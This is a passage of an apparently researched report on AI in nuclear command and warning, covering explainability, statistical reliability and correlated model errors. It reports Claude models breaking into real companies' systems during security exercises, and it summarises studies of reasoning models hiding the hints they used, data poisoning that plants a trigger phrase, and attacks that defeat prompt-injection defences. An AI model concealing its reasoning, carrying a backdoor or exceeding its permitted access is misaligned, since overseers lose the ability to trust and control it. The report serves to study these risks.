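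- **Predictable but not reliable.** In October 1960 the new warning radar at Thule mistook the rising moon for a missile attack. Once engineers understood the fault, an almanac would have told them when to expect the next false alarm.
- **Reliable but not explainable.** A handler can trust a good sniffer dog without knowing what the dog smells.

Predictability causes the most confusion. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, treats it as a separate requirement from understandability and gives the example of a drone mapping a network of tunnels. Its operators cannot know what it will do, because they do not know what it will find. The philosopher Nathan Wood (2024) replies in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that this is equally true of a soldier sent into the tunnels, or of the simplest computer program. Wood's test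 is whether people can predict the behaviour for a given situation. A hand-written threshold is predictable by this test, because an officer can tell from a reading whether it will trigger an alert. With a trained network, the officer can usually learn the output for a given reading only by running the network.

### Where the opacity comes from

*How the machine thinks*, an article on systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, traces opacity to deliberate secrecy, lack of technical training, and the nature and scale of machine learning, all three of which also apply to nuclear command.

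Contractors, as well as states, may keep how an AI component works secret. A company may be able to explain more about its model than its contract requires it to tell the armed forces. Marijan adds that forces in Ukraine use commercial tools that may never have been adequately tested for military work. Security clearances and stricter contracts can reduce this kind of opacity but not eliminate it, because an enemy who obtained a full account of how a system works could use it to corrupt the system's data.

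Even a simple program can be a black box to a user who lacks training. An officer could misread an attack score of 0.9 as a 90 per cent chance of attack with any software, and a course could correct that mistake. In *Two Black Boxes*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Murphy argues that AI developers and nuclear policymakers urgently need shared literacy because each group knows little about the other's field.

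The mathematics remains opaque even to a cleared, well-trained engineer who has every file. The engineer can print out each weight and repeat each multiplication by hand, but still lacks a true description of the calculation that is much shorter than the calculation itself. A hand-written rule is such a description, but a network with ten million weights may not have one, or at least not one that anyone has found.

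### Who needs an explanation, and how fast

The times below are inferences from the warning sequence and the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, not official figures.

| Who | What they need to know | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Which learned pattern caused an error, and what else would set it off | Weeks or months |
| Certifier | Where the component works, where it fails and how often | Months or years, before it enters service |
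| Watch officer | Whether this alarm comes from a missile or from something else | About one to six minutes |
| Head of state | How sure the officers are, and what evidence does not depend on the component | Whatever is left, perhaps five minutes of a 15-minute warning |
| Adversary | Whether the system could mistake an exercise for an attack, or act without a person | Years in peacetime, minutes in a crisis |

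One explanation cannot serve all of these people. Wood points out that soldiers would also have to be computer scientists to follow an explanation detailed enough to expose a flaw in the system's reasoning, while one short enough to use in combat would leave out the subtle factors most likely to matter. A watch officer would probably gain more from a list of the raw sensor readings behind the alarm than from any description of the network.

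A state has reasons both to explain its system to an adversary and to keep it secret. Russian officers might be reassured to learn how an American network distinguishes a missile test from an attack, but they would also learn how to make an attack look like a test.

Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, a report for the European Leadership Network, argues that opacity matters far less in software that picks the best route for a message than in software that informs a decision to use nuclear weapons. The project behind the report ran two tabletop exercises with experts from the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Participants often stressed that they wanted to understand the logic behind an AI system's output, and many chose traditional systems over AI for early warning and data analysis.

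### Models simple enough to read

The most direct way to get an explanation is to use a model that a person can read. A decision tree applies a short series of tests, such as whether a heat source is climbing and whether a radar has confirmed it. Because the model is its own explanation, the explanation is necessarily faithful, meaning it describes what produced the output. It can still mislead if a label misdescribes an input. A branch marked "radar confirmation" adds no independent evidence if the radar and satellite data both passed through the same faulty software.

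When a simple model is not accurate enough to replace a complex one, engineers can train it to imitate the complex model and use the imitation to explain the complex model's outputs. Marijan warns that such surrogates are only approximations, and cites scholars who call the result "ersatz understanding". For example, a decision tree might agree with a warning network on 99 per cent of readings from ordinary nights. The remaining 1 per cent would probably be unusual readings, which tend to be the source of false alarms. For those readings, the tree would explain an output that the network did not give.

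Alice Saltini, in a later policy brief, goes too far in writing that no current technique can make large models interpretable without some loss of performance (Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*). A simpler model may well perform worse, although the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that the loss is often negligible when the inputs are few and meaningful, as a list of radar measurements would be. Studying a finished network does not change its weights, so it does not reduce the network's accuracy, but the study may be incomplete or wrong.

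### Dividing the credit among sensors

Feature attribution leaves the network as it is and divides responsibility for one output among the inputs. A common version uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing out the winnings of a team. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the network's output when it receives only the inputs in S, so the last bracket is the change that i makes when it joins them. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average difference an input makes, over every order in which the inputs could arrive.

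An invented network has three inputs: a radar and two infrared satellites, A and B. It gives an attack score of 0.9 if the radar and at least one satellite report a missile, and zero otherwise. In this example, all three report one. Adding the radar first makes no difference. Adding it after one or both satellites raises the score by 0.9. This increase has a weight of 1/6 when only A is present, 1/6 when only B is present, and 1/3 when both are. Adding either satellite makes a difference only when the radar alone is already present.

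Radar: (1/6 × 0.9) + (1/6 × 0.9) + (1/3 × 0.9) = 0.60

Satellite A: 1/6 × 0.9 = 0.15

Satellite B: 1/6 × 0.9 = 0.15

The values add up to the score of 0.9, as they always do when the score with no inputs is zero. The radar alone would produce a score of zero, but an officer might conclude from the values that it is responsible for two thirds of the warning and would produce 0.60 by itself. Losing satellite A would change nothing, though the officer might expect it to lower the score by 0.15.

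Now suppose that a different network adds 0.60 for a radar report and 0.15 for each satellite report. Its Shapley values tonight are the same as the original network's. But if the alarm sounds at 0.5, a radar report alone will set it off in this network, which violates dual phenomenology. That can never happen in the original network. The Shapley values are correct for both networks, but an officer who sees only those three values cannot tell which network is running.

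In real systems, a network usually has to receive a number for every sensor, so engineers must choose one to stand in for an "absent" sensor, perhaps an average reading or a reading from a quiet night. Different choices give different values. Each added input also doubles the number of sets to run. Three sensors need 8 runs of the network, but 300 sources, as in Pathfinder, would need roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰, so in practice engineers estimate the values from a sample.

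For images, attribution is often shown as a heat map that highlights the most influential pixels. Wood recounts an example from Rudin in which two heat maps of the same picture looked almost identical, though one showed the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other showed the evidence for a transverse flute. A heat map for an image of the Arctic could likewise show an analyst that a bright patch mattered without showing whether the network had classed it as a rocket plume or a cloud.

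### A language model's stated reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is in plain language and covers the case at hand, but it can be an unfaithful explanation. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways this can happen. The text may justify an answer that the model's computation had already fixed. The model may need the extra computation that comes with writing more text, even though the words do not describe that computation. Or the choice of words may carry information in a code that a human reader would miss. Researchers test for coded information by paraphrasing the reasoning to see whether the answers get worse. They also delete or corrupt steps to test for words that do not contribute to the answer.

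To catch reasoning that merely justifies an answer, they plant hints. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours one option. If the answer switches to that option, they check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint:

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all switched answers

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known test of this kind in 2025, using six types of hint and questions from two standard academic benchmarks. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of cases when the model had used it, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so more detail did not indicate more honesty. When the researchers trained models in settings that rewarded using the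 hint, the models used hints more often, but their reasoning mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young repeated the test with 12 models whose weights anyone can download, asking 498 questions with and without hints. In more than 10,000 cases where a model switched its answer after a hint was added, its written reasoning acknowledged the hint about 70 per cent of the time, ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent by model. Of the five types of hint, the two acknowledged least often were a claim that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation (35.5 per cent) and the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor (53.9 per cent). These two results are the most relevant to a headquarters, where a question to a planning tool could easily include last week's assessment or a general's opinion.

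The exact percentages deserve little weight. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent in Anthropic's test and 74.8 per cent in Young's, which used blunter hints and a looser standard for what counted as an acknowledgement. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) had earlier reported 59 per cent for R1, against 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Even on identical text, Young's two methods of judging gave overall rates of 69.7 and 82.6 per cent. All three studies support the conclusion that reasoning models often leave out something that changed their answer.

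Users may not see the reasoning. Young used a keyword search and found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For one OpenAI model, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. A commander who received only the final answer would miss most such disclosures.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models also give unfaithful reasoning on standard questions, without artificially planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model's explanation of its own answer can change between identical runs, so an officer who asked twice for the reason might get two different ones.

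The most encouraging evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 leading models short descriptions, such as a patient's symptoms, and asked for a yes-or-no judgement and an explanation. Other language models then tried to predict the judgement on a case that differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure was the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

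gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The gain was between 11 and 37 per cent over 7,000 pairs of cases. With a gain of 30 per cent, a predictor who was right 80 per cent of the time would improve to 86 per cent. The models' explanations of themselves also helped more than explanations by other, stronger models, which suggests that the self-explanations contained information an outsider lacked.

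But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled every predictor. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes. A military planning tool could similarly cite a principle of restraint and then recommend the opposite when some unmentioned detail changed.

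It is unclear whether newer models give more faithful accounts of their reasoning. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) finds that larger models follow their written steps more closely, whereas Young found almost no relationship between a model's size and its tendency to acknowledge hints. Both findings can be true, since a model may follow every step it writes and still omit what prompted the first one. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Davies and Bearman found in November that no leading developer publishes a full set of faithfulness tests.

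### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also study the network's internal computations directly, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. The simplest tool is a probe, a small program trained to read some fact from the network's intermediate values. Research cited in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used probes on reasoning models and found that the answer was sometimes fixed well before the written reasoning ended. A probe can mislead because information may be present in a network without affecting its output. For example, a probe might recover the time of day from a plume detector that does not use it. To test whether a network uses a fact, researchers change the internal values that encode it and see whether the output changes.

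More ambitious studies trace a chain of such causes from input to output. In 2025 Anthropic researchers did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, a plausible explanation that did not match the computation the researchers had traced.

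This method's explanations can also differ from what the network actually does, because the researchers traced a more readable replacement for parts of the network, which imitates the original imperfectly. They reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Saltini's 2023 judgement that research on interpreting deep networks had "not yielded considerable results" is now out of date. But the newer results require specialists to work for hours on a single short prompt. That could help an engineer or a certifier, though it is far too slow for a watch officer.

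### Does opacity rule out nuclear use?

Saltini's 2025 brief lists four limitations that make current deep learning unfit for high-stakes military uses, above all nuclear decisions: opacity, unreliability, vulnerability to cyberattack and misalignment with human values. The argument about opacity is roughly that a leader should not act on a warning or recommendation that nobody can verify, that people can verify an output only if they know how the system reached it, and that nobody can know this about a large neural network, least of all in the few minutes of a nuclear alert. Saltini's earlier report concludes that the outputs of such systems in strategic decision-making would be "neither accountable nor verifiable".

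The weak step in Saltini's argument is the claim that verifying an output requires knowing how the system produced it. Officers dismissed the false attack of November 1979 without knowing its cause, and they could check a neural network's missile warning in the same way if some sensor data reached them by another route. The argument is much stronger for outputs that have no such check. If a language model concludes that an adversary's leaders are preparing to strike, or that a limited response would end the crisis, radar cannot confirm it. A leader using the model can only examine its stated reasons, and the tests of stated reasoning suggest that these may not be the reasons it reached that conclusion.

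Wood, by contrast, argues that explanations matter mainly to the people who design and repair a system. Its users need to predict when it will and won't work, and they can learn this by training with it, as soldiers do with dogs. Wood also thinks explanations can do harm by making a system seem safe for someone who barely knows it to use. Shanahan similarly worries that AI in nuclear command could give leaders false confidence in the information they see. A fluent but unfaithful explanation would make that worse.

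People rely on instruments that they cannot explain. Andrew Fishberg, a robotics researcher, discusses satellite navigation in a collection for the Washington think tank CSIS (Ahmed, Badu and colleagues (2025), *On the Horizon*). Few drivers could describe how GPS works, but engineers have measured its error and found that a good receiver is accurate to within three metres at least 95 per cent of the time. They therefore also know not to rely on GPS alone to keep a driverless car in its lane. However, drivers can trust GPS partly because engineers understand how it works, and engineers do not have that understanding of large neural networks. General anaesthetics are a better comparison, because doctors used them for more than a century without knowing how they worked. Doctors trusted them because they had seen them work in very large numbers of patients.

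American nuclear forces already think about reliability in this way. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) describes a 2020 Strategic Command instruction that sets rules for operational weapons testing and treats nuclear command and control as a system whose reliability can be measured. The tests give planners figures for how often a weapon works and how close it lands to its target. The Air Force can get these figures by firing an unarmed Minuteman missile from California and measuring the result.

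The case for proven reliability assumes that similar tests are possible for the AI component. There must be enough tests, they must resemble real use, and each must have a known right answer. The component must not change afterwards, and no enemy can be looking for inputs that the testers missed. Fighter combat comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, since an AI pilot can practise thousands of duels against human opponents, but nuclear warning does not. "What is the training data set we have for nuclear war?" the analyst Paul Scharre asked in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* (2025).

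Wood's argument also depends on the assumption that designers will set military AI cautiously, accepting more missed targets in return for fewer wrongful attacks. That assumption does not carry over to nuclear warning, where the trade is harder to make because missing a real attack could also be catastrophic.

Fishberg wants proof that a system will stay within safe limits even in the worst case, rather than explanations or average scores. Engineers can already prove narrow statements about some networks, for example that changing an image's brightness by less than a certain amount will not alter the output. But a proof covers only what someone can state precisely, and nobody can define exactly what a missile attack looks like in satellite data.

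Developers would have to use simulated attacks to make up for the lack of real data, as Saltini noted in 2023. A network might then learn to recognise a quirk of the simulator, such as plumes with unnaturally smooth edges. If the test cases came from the same simulator, the network would score very well but could still miss a real missile. Attribution methods or a study of the network's internals might reveal the mistake before the component entered service, so certifiers would have reason to want an explanation even for a network that had passed every test.

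## Why reliability is hard to show for events that almost never happen

A certifier who cannot tell why a neural network classified an event as it did has to rely on the network's record of how many events it has classified and how many it got wrong. In missile warning, this record is easy to misread. Attacks are so rare that most alarms from even a very accurate system will be false, and thousands of correct classifications are weak evidence about an error that might occur once in ten thousand events.

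### What an alarm is worth

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the calculation works. A warning system judges 1,000 sensor events a year and wrongly calls 1 in 10,000 of them an attack. It catches 99 per cent of real attacks, and the chance of a real attack in any one year is 1 in 1,000. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that an alarm is real. With events this rare, it reduces to a ratio of yearly averages:

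chance that an alarm is real = real alarms ÷ (real alarms + false alarms)

False alarms per year: 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1

Real alarms per year: 1/1,000 × 0.99 = 0.00099

Chance that an alarm is real: 0.00099 ÷ (0.00099 + 0.1) = 0.0098, or about 1 per cent

If a warning system is right about 99.99 per cent of harmless events, but harmless events outnumber attacks by a million to one, 99 of every 100 alarms will be false. An officer who hears the figure of 99.99 per cent could easily mistake it for the chance that an alarm is real. The example is also optimistic, because it assumes only one false alarm in ten years. Between November 1979 and June 1980, three false alarms led American forces to send up aircraft or start bomber engines.

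An operator could add a second sensor with the same error rates and count only the alarms that both sensors give. If their errors are independent, only 1 in 10,000 of the events that falsely trigger the first sensor will also trigger the second.

False double alarms per year: 0.1 × 1/10,000 = 0.00001

Real double alarms per year: 1/1,000 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.00098

Chance that a double alarm is real: 0.00098 ÷ (0.00098 + 0.00001) = 0.99, or about 99 per cent

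This arithmetic supports dual phenomenology, but requiring both sensors to detect an attack raises the chance of missing a real one from 1 per cent to 2 per cent. The reduction in false alarms also depends on the sensors' errors being independent. Suppose that a single cause triggers both sensors in 10 per cent of false alarms.

False double alarms per year: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, plus a negligible number of coincidences

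Chance that a double alarm is real: 0.00098 ÷ (0.00098 + 0.01) = 0.09, or about 9 per cent

Engineers call this a common-cause failure: one cause makes several supposedly independent safeguards fail together. The table repeats the calculation for other shares.

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Average time between false double alarms | Chance that a double alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
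| None | 100,000 years | 99% |
| 0.1% | About 9,000 years | 90% |
| 1% | About 1,000 years | 49% |
| 10% | 100 years | 9% |
| 100% | 10 years | 1% |

Even if only 1 per cent of false alarms are double alarms, a double alarm is as likely to be false as real. Nobody could measure so small a share by waiting for false alarms, because at one a decade, a hundred would take 1,000 years.

The result is just as sensitive to the assumed chance of an attack, which nobody knows. Suppose that in a crisis officers put the chance of an attack that day at 1 in 100. The system judges about 2.7 events a day, so they can expect 0.00027 false alarms and 0.0099 real ones that day, and a single sensor's alarm becomes 97 per cent likely to be real. The equipment has not improved, so all the extra confidence comes from the officers' estimate. If fear has made that estimate too high, the result will be too high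 as well.

### Where common causes come from

Dual phenomenology gives no protection against mistakes that enter before or after the measuring.

Warning systems that use different sensors could still make the same errors because of their training data. A satellite network and a radar network would learn from different measurements, but the developers might generate both sets from the same simulator of missile flights. If the simulator never included a research rocket rising from the Norwegian coast, both networks could learn to treat anything on that path as an attack, and the satellite would then confirm the radar's mistake. A shared vendor creates a similar risk, because two products may contain the same tracking code or receive the same faulty update at the same time.

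Fusion software, which merges the sensor streams, is the most vulnerable part because every warning passes through it. In June 1980, a fault in the equipment that prepared NORAD's messages generated reports of missiles that no sensor had detected. A trained fusion network could fail in a way that is harder to notice. If it had learned that satellites and radars usually agree, it might boost a faint radar return because a satellite had reported a launch, then display the return as confirmation. The officer would see two seemingly independent warnings that both depended on the satellite report.

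Engineers once hoped to make software errors independent by having separate teams write the same program. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, describes the best-known test of this idea. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000, but versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

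Language models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent expected from random choice. On another, they did so 42 per cent of the time, against an expected 13 per cent. Errors matched more often when two models shared a developer or a basic design, and also when both were accurate. If a buyer picks the two best models, their errors may therefore be less independent than those of two mediocre ones.

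The same pattern appears when models make forecasts, a task closer to what a command staff might want from them. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 questions about events with known outcomes to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Spiro suggests that overlapping training text, similar training on human feedback and similar designs could all contribute, but does not separate their effects.

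A standard formula turns such a correlation, ρ, into the number of independent forecasters that a group of N is worth:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model. Ten copies are therefore equivalent to 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent forecasters. A simulated betting market of ten copies did no better than one copy. By the same formula, Spiro's three models from three companies are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

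How much of this agreement is excessive depends on how much we would expect from unrelated models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that many models would get some hard questions wrong even if they had nothing in common, and that estimates of excess agreement change drastically with the allowance made for this. The distinction matters for deciding whether to blame the developers, but it does not help a watch officer. If an ambiguous scene misleads both components because it is hard to interpret, the second alarm adds as little evidence as it would if they had shared a vendor.

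This evidence comes from models answering exam questions, so it applies most directly to decision support. If a headquarters asked three companies' models whether an adversary was preparing to strike and got the same answer from all three, it would have little more than one opinion. A radar network and an infrared network would probably make less similar errors than two chatbots do, but nobody has published a comparable figure for sensors, and the table above shows how small that figure would have to be.

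### Counting tests

If a component fails on a fraction p of events, the chance that it passes n random trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers who want 95 per cent confidence look for the value of p at which such a perfect run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After n trials without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 representative trials with no failures. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 in total. The hypothetical warning system judges 1,000 events a year, so 30,000 live trials would take 30 years.

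Regulators have had to deal with the target of 1 in 10,000. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) cites it from the assessment of the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Some industries set much stricter targets. Butler and Finelli considered aircraft software that may fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights, and calculated that testing one copy would take more than a million years. Testing ten thousand copies in parallel would still take 114 years.

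Engineers also cannot reach such levels by repairing each fault as it appears, because the faults that remain are the rarest. Butler and Finelli examined a program that failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the aircraft standard, and the last would take some 340,000 years to appear. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examined other kinds of evidence, including backup systems and good engineering practice. It found that each kind could show reliability only up to a limit, often far below what the application required.

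Testing is even worse at showing that two components fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often, engineers could still run the system for a century, see no double failure, and wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

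These results do not transfer directly to missile warning, because warning systems receive inputs far less often. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, whereas the example system gets about three events a day. Butler and Finelli concede that engineers can test a system with such infrequent inputs much faster than it runs in operation. If a program received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 months of testing would be enough to check it against the aircraft standard. At that speed, 30,000 trials would take 50 minutes.

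So the number of trials may not be the obstacle. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that doubt had moved to whether the test set-up and the marking of the results could be trusted. They also rejected a view others had attributed to them, that no one can ever demonstrate a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 or 100,000. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), an overview of research for the British defence ministry, similarly concludes that statistical methods suit some software and are valuable where they do.

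### Why simulated attacks may be poor tests

Engineers can collect real evidence on false alarms by running a new component silently beside the existing system and recording how often it mistakes a sunlit cloud, a satellite or a space launch for an attack. They have almost no real data for estimating how often it would miss an attack. Showing that a component catches 99 per cent of attacks takes only about 300 successful trials (3 ÷ 0.01), but each trial has to be an attack, so nearly all of them must be simulated. Missile tests supply real plumes and radar tracks, but usually only one or a few at a time, and without an enemy trying to hide them.

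Simulated trials can also be so alike that they hardly count as separate. Suppose engineers write 100 attack plans and run each one 300 times with small random changes in weather and timing, for a total of 30,000 trials. If failure depends only on the plan, they have tested just 100 cases, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 ÷ 100, or 3 per cent, which is 300 times the 0.01 per cent that 30,000 independent trials would give.

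*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that failure-free runs may add nothing to an assessor's confidence unless other evidence rules out explanations for the lack of failures other than reliability. One such explanation is that whatever checks the results cannot recognise a failure. A few failures can make the record more convincing, because they show that the tests can detect them.

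A simulator contains only what its designers thought of. They have to guess how an enemy would combine decoys, jamming and missiles of a type not yet seen in flight, and the enemy has good reason to do something they didn't expect. Even the quiet-sky recordings have gaps, because decades of routine data may include very few days of crisis, when more aircraft fly, more radars are switched on and navies hold more exercises. Suppose 1 event in 1,000 is of a kind that the tests left out, and the component gets half of those wrong. Its real error rate is then at least 1 in 2,000, five times the certified limit, even though it passed all 30,000 trials.

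### How trained networks fail without warning

An untested event can involve distribution shift, a difference between a system's training data and the situation in which it is used. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program for recognising missiles. Developers had trained it on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an angle. When they switched to a sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly above, the program was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence score was 90 per cent.

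Paul Scharre fears the same thing on a larger scale. In the debate that Breaking Defense reported, he argued that a warning network might do well throughout peacetime and then fail when a crisis created new conditions. He also called AI systems "effectively blind" outside the scope of their training data. That is fair for a narrow image classifier like the one Simpson described, but too strong for the language models of 2026, which handle many tasks that their training never included.

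More capable models can still misjudge what kind of situation they are in. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security exercises that should not have had internet access. It said the models had tended to discount or misread evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal this problem because they never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

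A network can also learn an accidental cue that goes along with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. John Zech and colleagues found this in 2018 with networks that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays. The networks could identify which hospital system an image came from more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Pneumonia was far more common in one hospital's images than in another's, so an image's origin helped to predict the diagnosis. Accuracy fell when the researchers tried images from a hospital outside the training set. Similarly, if developers had used one particular satellite to record most of the test launches, a warning network could learn that recordings from that satellite usually contain missiles. Current language models pick up irrelevant cues too. In Young's 2026 tests, models changed their answers when given the supposed opinion of a professor.

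A system is overconfident when the probabilities it states are higher than the rate at which it is right. All three models in Spiro's study overestimated how likely events were to happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The same bias in a warning system would produce more false positives. Spiro also scored the forecasts by their average squared error, where lower is better and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. On questions whose outcomes the models had probably not seen in training, the models scored between 0.21 and 0.25, while human forecasters scored 0.10.

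Those models are now old, and developers have reduced the problem in some settings. In September 2025 OpenAI compared two of its models on short factual questions. The older model declined to answer 1 per cent of them and got 75 per cent wrong. The newer one declined 52 per cent and got 26 per cent wrong, while giving almost as many right answers. OpenAI's researchers blamed guessing partly on benchmarks that give no credit for admitting uncertainty. But developers correct overconfidence by comparing stated probabilities with outcomes, and they have no such outcomes for nuclear attacks.

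The inputs that caused the failures described so far arose by chance, but an enemy can choose inputs deliberately. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a neural network misclassified it as a speed-limit sign in 85 per cent of video frames from a moving car. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences meant to protect language models from malicious instructions. The developers of most of these defences had reported almost no successful attacks. By adapting their methods to each defence, Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

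The 3/n bound applies only to inputs that arrive at random. A component that fails on one input in a billion is very reliable under that condition, but someone who finds that input can send it deliberately and make the component fail.

Someone who can alter a model's training data can plant a weakness instead of searching for one. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 corrupted documents were enough to make a language model write gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared. The number stayed roughly the same for models of up to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The fault was simple and the models were fairly small, so the experiment does not show that anyone could plant a subtler fault in a leading model as easily. But passing tests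 is poor evidence against sabotage, because a model with such a fault would behave normally in all 30,000 trials unless one of them happened to contain the phrase.

In *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, a study for the Institute for Security and Technology, Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) list poisoned data, forged datasets and poorly protected contractors among the ways an attacker could interfere with nuclear command. They give no example of anyone doing this to an AI component of such a network. They also note that an attacker need not produce a false alarm, because leaders who suspect their data is corrupt may be unable to decide anything and could then disbelieve a true warning.

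### Did older software have the same problem?

Much of this also applies to ordinary software. Butler and Finelli were writing about hand-written programs, as were Littlewood and Strigini. The rare-event arithmetic is the same whether a person or a machine raises the alarm. The warning radar that mistook the rising moon for a missile attack in 1960 had encountered a condition its designers had not allowed for, which is essentially distribution shift. If the difficulty of arranging 30,000 trials were enough reason to reject a trained network, it would also be enough reason to reject most of the software already in nuclear command.

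Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that testing was never enough for critical systems, and that engineers also need to know how a system works and how it fails. They can learn this about older, hand-written software by reading the code. If a rule raises an alarm above a brightness of 500, engineers who have read the rule and tested it at 499 and 501 also know what it will do at 50 and at 5,000. When they test a trained network on one input, they learn how it handles that input and perhaps others very close to it, but its behavior on untested inputs remains largely unknown. Older software therefore needed fewer tests for the same degree of confidence, because engineers could work out what it would do between the tested inputs and beyond them.

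The advantage of readable software is large for a short program with one job and much smaller for a sprawling network of old computers. Nobody knew exactly how all the instructions in NORAD's warning computers interacted, for example, so Bloomfield and Rushby overstate the case when they write of such software that we know "exactly how it works". Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that hardly anyone had collected evidence on how well the recommended methods work, such as how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false.

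Updates further widen the difference between rule-based programs and neural networks. Editing a rule often leaves the rest of a program unchanged, but a retrained network is in effect a new component, so its old test record no longer applies. If the armed forces retrained a warning network every year to keep up with new missiles, its live record would never exceed 1,000 events. That record could support a bound of 3 in 1,000 at best, which is 30 times too weak.

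For these reasons, Bloomfield and Rushby would treat any trained component as an untrusted black box and have something outside it check its output while it runs. Conventional software can check some outputs, such as a claim that a radar is tracking an object. Checking a claim that a faint heat source is a missile plume may require another trained network. Bloomfield and Rushby would accept a second network if it differed enough from the first, but the studies of correlated errors suggest that even networks from different companies can be too similar.

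## How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

Language models are candidates for advising people on how to respond to a missile warning, though not for launching weapons. No sensor can check such advice, and even if people make every decision, a model could influence which options they consider. Researchers have put models into simulated nuclear crises to study what the models recommend and whether they recommend the same thing when asked again.

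### Early experiments

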